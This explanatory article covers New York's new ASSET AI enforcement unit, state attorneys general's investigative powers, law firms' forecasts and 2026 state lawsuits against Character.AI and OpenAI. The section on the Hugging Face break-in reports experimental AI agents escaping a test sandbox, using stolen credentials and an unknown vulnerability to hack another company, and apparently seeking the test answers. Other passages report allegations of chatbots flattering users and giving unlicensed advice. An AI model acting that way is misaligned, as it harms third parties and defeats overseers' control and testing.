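# New York's ASSET Unit as a Sign of More State AI Investigations in 2027

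## The ASSET unit and how state attorneys general investigate companies

In November 2026, New York's attorney general created a team to enforce the state's AI laws. Several law firms see this as a sign that attorneys general in many states will open more AI investigations in 2027. They are inferring what dozens of other offices will do from one office's staffing decision.

An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the state's behalf. On 17 November, New York's AG, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will enforce state AI laws, give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the AG's office, and draft policy proposals. The main law it will enforce is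 the RAISE Act, which from 1 January 2027 requires developers of the most capable AI models to meet transparency rules and report incidents. The unit's work extends well beyond the big AI laboratories to data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, according to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026).

Cristy Phillips, until now special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit. The unit sits inside that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). A separate state office called DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services, is responsible for registering the large developers and receiving their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates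 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The unit's eventual size is not publicly known. James said that hiring was under way, but neither her weekly summary nor the reports in StateScoop and EconoTimes give a headcount or budget. Size matters for any forecast because a unit of thirty lawyers could carry a much larger caseload than a unit of three. The consumer protection divisions of state AG offices ranged from two people to 45, according to *Consumer Protection* (Stempson, 2018), a chapter of the AGs' own handbook. Even without a staffing figure, Compliance Week placed the unit in a wider state campaign two days after the announcement, with the headline *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

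Creating the unit also gave James no new legal power. Her authority over AI companies comes from statutes, several of them much older than the technology. The unit may change how often and how well her office uses them. Following a case from start to finish shows where extra staff would make a difference.

### From complaint to court order

Many cases begin when a customer complains to the AG about a business. In many offices, the staff first try to mediate, which works only if both sides cooperate. The AG represents the state, not the customer, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101*. A single complaint therefore seldom matters much to enforcement, but many similar complaints do. North Carolina's office received more than 20,000 written complaints in one year, and its staff log them in a database to spot trends that need investigating, according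 to *State AGs and Consumer Protection*.

AI products fit this system badly in one respect. Customers can complain that a chatbot invented a refund policy, but they can't see how the developer tested the model or protected the data behind it, as employees can. In September 2026, two months before she announced the unit, James issued an alert asking workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert named no company or investigation.

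No AG can pursue everything that comes in, so the office then has to choose. Stempson says the choice depends on how many people the practice affects and how badly, whether they are especially vulnerable, whether a case would develop the state's law, whether consumers have another remedy, the value of the publicity, and the AG's own view of what is important. These criteria leave AGs a lot of discretion, so they can prioritize AI cases or let them drop as their interest changes, without any change in the law.

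Once the office has picked a target, it can send an investigative subpoena, which many states call a civil investigative demand. This is a legal demand for documents, sworn written answers or testimony, made before any lawsuit. Most people who sue a company have no such power, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) notes, and must file a case before they can demand evidence. The threshold for issuing a subpoena is also low. In *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*, a New York court held that the AG could issue one without first proving that the company had committed repeated fraud, since the purpose of the investigation was to find that out.

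This broad power attracts criticism. The readings in Open Casebook include a 2024 *Texas Tribune* article on the Texas AG's use of consumer protection law against political targets. Forecasts about investigations are also hard to test, because a subpoena is not a court filing and outsiders often learn of one only if the company or the AG's office discloses it. Lawsuits and settlements are easier to count, but they come later, so a surge of investigations in early 2027 might not show up in public records for a year or more.

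Companies start negotiating almost as soon as the demand arrives. AGs typically ask for a very wide range of data and documents, and Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) advises companies to negotiate the scope early. Kelley Drye's training session *Your Client’s AI Drew a State AG Inquiry* already teaches business lawyers how to narrow such a demand in AI matters and avoid escalation during the first 30 days. Before James sues under New York's main consumer protection statute, she must normally notify the company and give it five business days to explain why she should not. She can skip that step if she is seeking urgent temporary relief from a court and finds that a warning would be against the public interest.

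Many investigations end in a settlement, commonly in one of two forms. In New York, the AG can accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise to stop the practice, instead of filing a lawsuit. Section 63 of the Executive Law, published by the New York State Senate as *General duties* (2025), treats a later breach of that promise as proof that the company violated the underlying law, unless the company can rebut it. In 2025, the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital settled with James for $200 million through an assurance of this kind, over claims that it had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The other common form is a consent decree. The AG files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and a judge signs the terms. Breaking those terms can put the company in contempt of court.

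If talks fail, the AG sues. A court can then order the company to stop the conduct (an injunction), repay customers (restitution) and pay civil penalties. New York's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). One such penalty would be trivial for a technology company, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 10,000 misled customers separately, the maximum would be $50 million.

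Money is often the smaller part of the outcome. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) found that during 2025 James's office increasingly combined payments with outside monitors, industry bans and required changes to business operations. In a case outside technology, described in the same weekly summary as the ASSET unit, her office filed a contempt motion against a Syracuse landlord who had ignored a court order to deal with lead hazards in his rental properties. He now has 180 days to sell all of them and may never own or manage rental units in the state again. For an AI company, the equivalent would be an order to redesign or withdraw a product.

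AGs sometimes lose, and losing can be expensive. A news report assigned in Open Casebook covers a 2023 order that Washington State's AG pay $4.2 million in fees in a consumer case. An office with few specialists has reason to hesitate before taking a new legal theory about AI to trial against a well-funded defendant. In-house technical staff would probably help most in such cases.

### Deceptive, unfair and abusive practices

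Every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce. These laws forbid deceptive business practices and, in many states, unfair ones. The law firm Benesch observes that an AI system producing misleading output can fall under them without new legislation.

A practice is deceptive when it gives people a false impression. For example, James's office has warned that scammers use AI to generate a video or voice of a celebrity endorsing an investment, and viewers who believe the endorsement hand over their money. If the advertisement made clear that the celebrity was synthetic and had endorsed nothing, the deception claim based on the endorsement would mostly disappear, whatever else was wrong with the investment.

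Unfairness does not require a lie. Under New York's definition, which closely follows federal law, a practice is unfair if it passes three tests: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Pricing by algorithm shows how this might work. In January 2026 James was investigating the grocery-delivery company Instacart over allegations that it charged shoppers significantly different prices for the same product, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026). Suppose that every price on every screen was accurate. Nobody has been told anything false, yet some shoppers paid more, and a shopper who sees only her own price can hardly avoid an overcharge she does not know about. The company's best answer would probably come at the third test, where it could argue that the same system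 gives other shoppers discounts. (New York's unfairness rule was not yet in force when Axios reported the investigation, so the case illustrates the test and says nothing about James's actual legal theory.)

New York also bans a third category, abusive practices. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand the terms of a product, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of that person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the business to act for them. The reliance provision could apply to AI, most obviously where a company promotes a chatbot as a trusted financial adviser and the chatbot quietly steers users toward products that pay the company a commission.

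### New York's general powers

James has two main statutes for such cases. The older, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, dates from 1956 and covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and persistent fraud or illegality in business. The public knows it mainly from James's civil case against Donald Trump. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) notes that her office has also used it against nursing homes, debt relief companies and businesses that have little contact with consumers.

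Section 63(12) suits AI cases well. Its definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so one change to a chatbot with a million users could meet that definition on its first day. The word "illegal" also allows the AG to build a case on violations of other laws. This is presumably why the September alert to AI workers could mention federal statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, alongside New York's own data-security law. The section also includes its own subpoena power, which continues after the AG has gone to court.

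The other statute, section 349 of the General Business Law, prohibited only deceptive acts for decades. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which James proposed and Governor Kathy Hochul signed, added unfair and abusive acts, effective 17 February 2026. Orrick (2026) called this the first major update to the law in 45 years. The legislature made the change because a ban on deception alone had proved insufficient to protect New Yorkers, according to the New York State Senate's *Purpose and intent of article*.

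Before the Act, state courts had generally required the AG to show that a practice was "consumer-oriented", meaning roughly that it affected the public at large rather than being a private dispute. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), drops that requirement for the AG. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, the old standard survives, but this does not match the statute's wording on AG cases. James can now act for a small firm harmed by an AI vendor's contract terms as well as for a household. She can also sue companies based in other states if they do business in New York.

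Under the Act, private plaintiffs can still sue under section 349 only over deceptive practices, while the AG can also sue over unfair or abusive ones. If an AI product harms New Yorkers without misleading them, class-action lawyers cannot bring the unfairness claim. The number of such claims will therefore depend on the time and skill available in the AG's office, which is a reason to take even a small specialist team seriously.

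Section 349 also gives companies a complete defence if federal rules cover the practice and they comply with those rules. New federal standards for AI products could therefore make this defence available to more AI companies and weaken Section 349 as an enforcement tool, even if Congress never overrode the statute.

### Why states investigate together

An AI company usually sells the same product in every state, but each AG can investigate it only under the laws they have authority to enforce. Separate investigations in all fifty states would duplicate work and burden the company, so AGs often run a multistate action, in which several offices coordinate an investigation or a set of lawsuits against one company. They can share the cost and ask for the same changes everywhere. Stempson notes that companies sometimes request a multistate action because it lets them resolve all the claims at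 once.

In a multistate investigation, one or more lead states and an executive committee put in most of the time and money. If the company settles, each participating state normally files its own version of the agreement in its own courts. According to Troutman's *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), some companies learn of a case through a demand from a single state, and others only when an outside lawyer calls to say that a coalition is already at work.

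State attorneys general (AGs) have pursued companies jointly since a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s. The largest example is the 1998 tobacco agreement with 46 states, under which the industry has paid more than $200 billion. A closer parallel for AI is the case against Equifax, a credit-reporting company whose 2017 data breach exposed information on nearly 150 million people. Its settlement with 50 AGs included a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and required security changes. As of 2021, there were usually 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year across all industries, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*.

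The most concrete way the ASSET unit could produce more investigations elsewhere is by building cases that other states can join. An office with two consumer lawyers and no AI expert is unlikely to investigate a frontier developer alone, but it can join a case that New York's specialists have already built. Other states would not need to copy the unit, but New York would have to lead, and so far James has promised technical help only to the divisions and bureaus of her own office.

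## The law firms' reading: a new unit means more investigations

In November 2026, law firms writing on Legal500, a directory that ranks law firms, presented the ASSET unit as a sign that state AGs will open more AI investigations in 2027. One of them, Crowell & Moring, wrote an alert dated 25 November and titled *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*.

Crowell & Moring forecast the increase before the unit existed. On 5 November, twelve days before James's announcement, the firm published *2026 State Attorney General Elections*, which argued that the election results "point to increased enforcement in 2027". It highlighted AI, consumer protection, antitrust, health care and data centers. The firm told businesses to prepare for more investigations under existing laws, but cautioned that although campaign promises show an AG's priorities, their timing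 and implementation remain uncertain. Because the firm based its forecast mainly on the elections, the unit could at most have strengthened it.

"More AI investigations" could mean several different things:

- James's office opens more of them than it did in 2026.
- AGs in other states open more.
- Other states create AI units of their own, which may or may not lead to more cases.

The unit is direct evidence only about James's office. Other AGs have their own budgets, laws and voters. A state also doesn't need a similar unit to open more cases, and creating one wouldn't guarantee that it does.

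### More investigations by New York

The first reason to expect more investigations from New York is that the office was already active, so it seems unlikely to leave a new enforcement team idle. In its review of 2025, Gibson Dunn lists a judgment of more than $1 billion in the office's campaign against predatory small-business lenders and payday lenders. The office also sent cease-and-desist letters that effectively shut down 26 online "sweepstakes casinos", and it continued a lawsuit over a social media platform's allegedly addictive design.

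Very little of that list concerns AI, though. AI also wasn't prominent when James explained why she wanted the power to sue over unfair and abusive practices. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), she said the new law would strengthen enforcement against hidden fees, unfair billing, and abuses by lenders, loan servicers and health care companies.

James's investigation of Instacart is a closer guide. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that she opened it under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires companies to tell shoppers clearly when they use personal data to set prices. That law took effect on 10 November 2025, and the investigation began the following January. If James moved as quickly on the RAISE Act, she would open her first investigation under it before the end of March 2027. This is only one example, and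 it probably overstates how quickly she would act. Anyone with a phone can check whether a shopping app displays a pricing notice, but it is much harder to see from outside whether an AI developer has broken its own safety rules.

One way the unit could raise the number of investigations is through institutional pressure. James has given the team a name, a leader and a public launch, and she will want results to point to when she next asks for money. Neither Cleary Gottlieb nor Gibson Dunn makes this argument, but it is a reasonable guess about how public offices work. Its weakness is that the unit also works on policy, so it could have a busy first year without opening many cases.

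Investigations also take less work after the first one. In the first investigation of a chatbot company, staff have to learn what records exist (safety tests, conversation logs, earlier versions of the model) and which to demand. They can reuse most of that knowledge in the next investigation. Cleary Gottlieb makes a similar point when it describes AGs building on their experience from cases during the first Trump administration, although it is writing about state enforcement in general.

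Cleary's best example is cryptocurrency. New York created a licensing system for the industry in 2015. In 2023 James's office announced settlements with two crypto companies, one through a multistate coalition, and sued the former chief executive of a third, Celsius. The Galaxy Digital settlement followed in 2025, and the office now has a web page for crypto complaints. If AI enforcement develops the same way, companies should expect a steady run of cases over several years, and 2027 may not stand out.

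The ASSET unit's caseload could also overstate the increase in investigations, because the Bureau of Internet and Technology would have handled some of those AI cases anyway. In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a dedicated privacy team in June 2024 and a settlement soon afterwards, according to Fishel and Gouverneur (2025). Investigations of large companies rarely finish that fast, so his office had probably started this one before the team existed. The ASSET unit's first settlement may likewise come from work that began before November.

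Even with these doubts, the safest of the forecasts is that investigations will increase in New York. The office has new powers, a new AI statute about to take effect, and people whose main job is to use them.

### More investigations by other states

For the rest of the country, the firms mainly argue that states are doing work that federal agencies have dropped. Cleary Gottlieb says the Trump administration has moved away from enforcement in areas such as consumer finance and the environment, and that AGs are stepping in, helped by new state laws and larger budgets, especially in California and New York. Cleary's alert covers consumer protection and privacy, financial marketing, health care, and environmental claims, but it does not discuss AI. Applying this argument to AI requires assuming that AGs will treat AI as another area where federal enforcement is lacking and they should step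 in.

Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) supports that assumption. It argued in June that state AGs, not federal regulators, were leading AI enforcement, and that a company could face several investigations at once. In California, for example, AG Rob Bonta began a sweep in January of retailers, grocers and hotels over "surveillance pricing", which means setting prices using customers' personal data. Gibson Dunn notes that Bonta explicitly presented the sweep as a response to the federal government's abandonment of consumer protection.

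This argument applies better to Democratic AGs than to Republican ones, who often act in support of the administration's policies. A national increase would need a motive that both parties share. For AI, that motive is most likely child safety, because a Republican AG who has no complaint about federal enforcement can still investigate a chatbot that has sexual conversations with teenagers. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 state and territory AGs wrote to 13 companies about minors' use of AI chatbots. Gibson Dunn lists AI among a handful of issues on which the two parties' AGs have aligned.

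Gibson Dunn also gives figures for the larger budgets. The Illinois legislature approved $85.7 million for its AG's office in fiscal year 2026, an increase of 22.4 percent. Utah's AG received $4.1 million in new ongoing funding to retain attorneys and hire more staff. California set aside $25 million, but that money is for litigation against the federal government and is shared with other state agencies, so it is weak evidence of how many companies the state will investigate. Gibson Dunn does not tie any of these sums to AI.

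New staff may matter as much as new money. Citing the *New York Times*, Gibson Dunn reports that thousands of lawyers have left federal agencies since January 2025 and that many have joined Democratic AGs' offices or advocacy groups. A former federal investigator hired by a state already knows how to run a large case against a company, but may not understand AI.

Crowell based its forecast on the elections. Cozen O'Connor's *Navigating the 2026 AG Elections* (2026) counted 31 AG races, 11 of them for open seats, which will bring in new AGs. AI also mattered to voters. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills that people blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale published this the day James announced her unit and advised AI companies to assess their exposure in states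 with new AGs.

New leadership does not always mean more enforcement. After the 2025 elections, Skadden lawyers Griswold, Ridgway and Hutchins wrote in *Corporate Compliance Remains Critical as State Enforcement Initiatives Gain Momentum* that new state leadership often signals a change in the AG's approach to enforcement. They thought the 2025 results had added momentum to enforcement, but an AG who won by campaigning on electricity bills may spend 2027 fighting utilities and data centers and hardly look at AI products.

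None of these causes depends on the ASSET unit. Eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, a month before James's announcement, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. If AI investigations increase nationwide in 2027, it would be a mistake to credit New York's new unit without evidence that it contributed.

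Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes a standing forum led by Utah's Republican AG and North Carolina's Democratic AG, in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft. Crowell thought the forum might lead to more coordinated enforcement or policy. New York's specialists could share what they learn with other states through a group like this. But the task force also aims to develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers, and if companies adopted them, some AGs might see less reason to investigate.

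### More units like this one

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that other states will copy the unit. Neither Cleary Gottlieb nor Gibson Dunn predicts this, and Crowell's task force alert is about coordination between existing offices.

Hollingsworth's *What We're Watching in 2026* (2026) notes that large AG offices such as New York's and California's already have bureaus or sections built around their priorities, so creating one for AI is a fairly ordinary step for a big office. It can also be cheap, since a newly elected AG who promised action on AI could move four lawyers into a new team and announce it the same week.

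Because new units are easy to create, they are poor evidence of new investigations. If an office moves four lawyers from privacy cases to AI cases, its overall capacity doesn't increase. Such a team would also have less to do in a state without a law like the RAISE Act, where it would have to rely mostly on general consumer protection law.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Almost two years before the unit, Crowell & Moring's *States are Taking Action on Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) similarly predicted that the trend of state action on AI was likely to continue. Much of its evidence was guidance from the AGs of Massachusetts, Oregon and New Jersey on how their existing laws applied to AI. The alert's main example of enforcement against an AI developer's claims was a Texas settlement with a health care technology company over the accuracy of its product.

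The prediction was right about the direction, as the letter from 44 AGs, the pricing investigations in New York and California, and the lawsuits against OpenAI came later. Other firms made similar forecasts in the meantime. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* predicted that states would look for creative ways to use their existing powers to bring AI cases. In February 2026, Hollingsworth expected a "significant responsive uptick" in state enforcement generally.

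However, these forecasts were easy to get right. They gave no number of cases and no baseline, so even a small increase would have confirmed them. They also show that firms predicted more state enforcement in years with no ASSET unit, which means the unit is a new example for a view they already held.

### What the firms have to gain

The firms that make these forecasts also sell legal defence in AG investigations. Crowell & Moring's practice page, *State Attorneys General*, warns that companies can struggle to know whether they will be the next target, which can create "an unexpected crisis situation". It offers "regulatory check-ups" and advertises lawyers who are former senior officials of the New Jersey and District of Columbia AG offices. Cleary Gottlieb ends its alert by offering help with investigations. Gibson Dunn does the same, and labels its alerts "Attorney Advertising". Federal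 retreat gives firms another reason to promote this work. Cleary notes that enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission has dropped dramatically, and lawyers who defended those cases need other work.

The firms may be right despite their commercial interest. Their lawyers handle the subpoenas, so they may notice a rise in investigations early. They also spend time with the decision-makers. Crowell & Moring's *Attorneys General Are Watching the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* drew on a regional meeting of AGs that the firm attended. The alerts also include facts that make state enforcers look less formidable. Gibson Dunn's review of New York, for instance, reports that James's office lost an appeal in an antitrust case against a national pharmacy chain.

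The bias is more likely to affect what the firms choose to publish. A firm has little to gain from telling clients that next year will be quiet, so ten firms agreeing that enforcement will rise is much weaker evidence than ten neutral observers agreeing. The firms' descriptions of statutes and lawsuits are easy to check and generally deserve trust, but their predictions about the number of investigations deserve more caution, particularly for states other than New York, unless the firms say how many they are already seeing.

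## The view that the wave began in 2026 under ordinary consumer law

On 16 November, the day before James announced the ASSET unit, California became at least the twelfth state since January to sue a company that makes AI chatbots when it sued OpenAI. These cases support the view, different from the law firms', that state enforcement against AI companies rose sharply in 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law and that the unit is a product of that wave.

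Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the trend on 23 October, more than three weeks before James announced her unit. He saw AGs quickly starting to use the legal theory that had just worked against social media companies against AI developers. If he is right, investigations would probably keep growing in 2027 even if New York had never created the unit.

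### Why the states needed no AI law

The argument that ordinary consumer law covers AI predates most of the lawsuits. On 25 February, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a memorandum on how the state's existing laws apply to AI. In March, the law firm Buchalter discussed the memorandum in *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) and sorted the likely cases into four types.

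A lender whose software unlawfully turns down applicants of one race would face a discrimination claim. A company that ignores customers' requests to delete their data would face a privacy claim, and one that exaggerates what its AI can do would face a deception claim. Competitors that use an algorithm to coordinate their prices would face an antitrust claim. The state does not have to prove anything special about AI in any of these cases. The Texas settlement that Crowell & Moring cited in January 2025 involved a deception claim about a health care product's accuracy, and Texas relied on its general Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

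States can also use licensing laws. In July, PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported a Troutman analysis, which found that regulators generally accept a doctor or lawyer using AI as an assistant but object when a company markets the AI as a replacement for one. Troutman cited Pennsylvania's enforcement action against the chatbot company Character.AI as a landmark example.

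The lawsuits are better evidence than the memorandum or Buchalter's account, because AGs risked time and money on the theory. A memorandum shows only what an AG believes about his own powers, and Buchalter, like the firms discussed earlier, was offering to help clients prepare.

### Kentucky sues Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. On 8 January, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US* (Swift, 2026) reports that the state called it the first US regulatory suit against a chatbot company.

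Coleman alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material, and manipulation. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Coleman says that until late 2025 the app accepted any birthdate a user entered.

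The first two of Coleman's five counts rest on Kentucky's general Consumer Protection Act, the second targeting the collection of children's data. The third relies on a state data protection law that had taken effect a week before he sued. The other two draw on narrower statutes, the state constitution and the principle that nobody should keep unjust profits. Coleman wants an injunction, the profits, and $2,000 for each willful violation.

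Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, a step it described as going much further than the law required. Coleman still sued the company, and he alleges that its age checks don't work. He makes that allegation "on information and belief", which means he does not yet claim direct proof.

The case may never produce a useful judgment. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October and named possible litigation costs and "regulatory engagement" among the causes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware, Citing High Costs* (2026). It owes more than $50 million, and the auction of its assets opens with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue an enforcement case but not collect money through it.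 Kentucky could still win an injunction, but it would probably collect little of any penalty.

### Florida sues OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April, after authorities said the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting and said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). On 1 June, Uthmeier filed a separate civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

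The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that the whole public shares. Much of the complaint compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. One campaign promoted ChatGPT as an aid to running a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Against these claims, Uthmeier cites an international study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors. The study is weak support for his point because it dates from October 2025 and covered several companies' products, and by June OpenAI had released newer models that can search the web.

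Uthmeier's other allegations are much graver. He says ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, and made minors dependent on it while OpenAI collected their data without parental oversight. He wants to hold Altman personally liable, arguing in part that Altman chose which features to release. He also expressly rules out any federal claim. A company can usually move a case to federal court if it includes a federal claim, so leaving them out improves his chances of staying in Florida state court.

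The complaint asks the court to stop the alleged practices in Florida and end the public nuisance. In late September the state also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, according to a Reuters report that Zweifel-Keegan cites. Courts in consumer cases normally order a company to stop misleading people or pay them back, so such an order would be extraordinary. Zweifel-Keegan, writing almost four weeks after the request, mentions no ruling on it.

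OpenAI responded to the suit by describing its safeguards for minors, which include parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age. If the company can't tell how old someone is, it defaults to the more protective version, according to its statement in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

### Dozens of states investigate together

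Eleven days after Florida sued, James served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a multistate investigation. HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that dozens of states were taking part. James asked for records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, protections for minors and older people, the company's models, and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

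James, along with officials from much of the country, was already demanding records from the world's best-known AI company five months before she announced the ASSET unit. This is the strongest evidence against treating the unit as the start of the wave. The subpoena covers most of the subjects an AI specialist would ask about, though the unit may help her staff understand the answers.

The investigation is also the hardest of these cases to assess, because nobody outside it knows what OpenAI has handed over. It could end in a national settlement, a series of lawsuits, or no action.

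### The Hugging Face break-in

Until the summer, the states were mainly concerned with what chatbots said to people. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, when the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

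In August, 15 states with Republican AGs, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, opened an inquiry into the incident. Few details of the inquiry are available, and it has not produced a joint lawsuit. But it widened what states were willing to investigate, from a product on sale to how a company tests models in its own laboratory. Two months later, Bird included the same subject in a lawsuit.

### The eight lawsuits of 14 October

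On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Litigation over social media partly explains the timing. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The claims against OpenAI closely resemble those against Meta. They allege that the company told parents its product was safe, designed it to keep children hooked, and collected children's data without proper consent.

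Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states still filed separately because, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the AGs want to try the cases before local juries. Separate suits are also harder for OpenAI to dispose of, since winning in Idaho would not end the case in Kansas.

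Arizona's AG, Kris Mayes, the only Democrat in the group, relied on consumer protection law alone. Zweifel-Keegan treats her suit as a guide to the others. It contains five groups of allegations:

1. OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, the human oversight behind it, and its App Store ratings.
2. OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users. The examples are a chatbot that seems human and one that flatters people, both of which can make users dependent on it.
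3. OpenAI acted unfairly by designing a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. OpenAI acted unfairly by offering medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed, unverified and often inaccurate.
5. OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking incidents that followed.

The false statements are probably the easiest to prove, because Mayes can compare what OpenAI told parents with ChatGPT's replies to their children. The dark patterns are harder to prove because flattery can be an accidental result of training a model on what users like. She will need evidence of what OpenAI knew and intended, most of which is inside the company.

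OpenAI will probably respond to the two unfairness claims by arguing that the benefits outweigh the harm, particularly on advice, since many people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form can't easily see a professional. The advice claim also has the widest reach, because a bank or pharmacy whose chatbot answers the same kinds of questions could face it too, even if another company built the model.

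The hacking claim is the hardest to fit under consumer law. The direct victim of the July break-in was another company, and the escape of a different, experimental model from a test doesn't obviously mean that people who pay for ChatGPT were misled about the product. OpenAI itself also announced the incident on 21 July. Mayes will probably need to point to other incidents, or to important details that OpenAI left out.

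Other states added claims that avoid some of these difficulties. Arkansas included negligence, public nuisance and defective design, which treat ChatGPT roughly like a car with bad brakes. Promises made in advertising matter much less to those claims. Arkansas also sued under its Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, alleging that OpenAI collected minors' personal information for targeted advertising and in other ways that the Act bans.

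Montana used its general privacy law, alleging that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location data without consent. The same law forbids a company to use design features that significantly increase or prolong a minor's use of a service, unless the minor consents or, for a younger child, a parent does. This could be more effective against addictive design than Arizona's consumer statute, because Montana would not have to show that OpenAI lied. It would have to show that a feature kept teenagers on ChatGPT much longer and that nobody consented to it.

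Iowa also highlighted harm to older residents, which can bring higher penalties, and added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Across the eight suits, the states want civil penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the evidence so far, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, is limited and mostly shared. That suggests the eight offices sued without waiting for the June investigation, or any other, to produce internal documents.

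OpenAI answered that its protections for young people led the industry and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company also said it wanted policies that covered every AI company and "not just one company". That last point is a weak defence against a deception claim, because a company can't excuse a misleading statement by showing that its rivals make similar ones. But if the rivals do have the same problems, they are the obvious next targets.

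### Texas and California follow

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. Its AG, Ken Paxton, relied on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a state law to protect children online. He alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, is less reliable than OpenAI claims, and pretends to have human emotions so that users will trust it. According to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026), he wants a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors, independent safety reviews, and $10,000 per violation.

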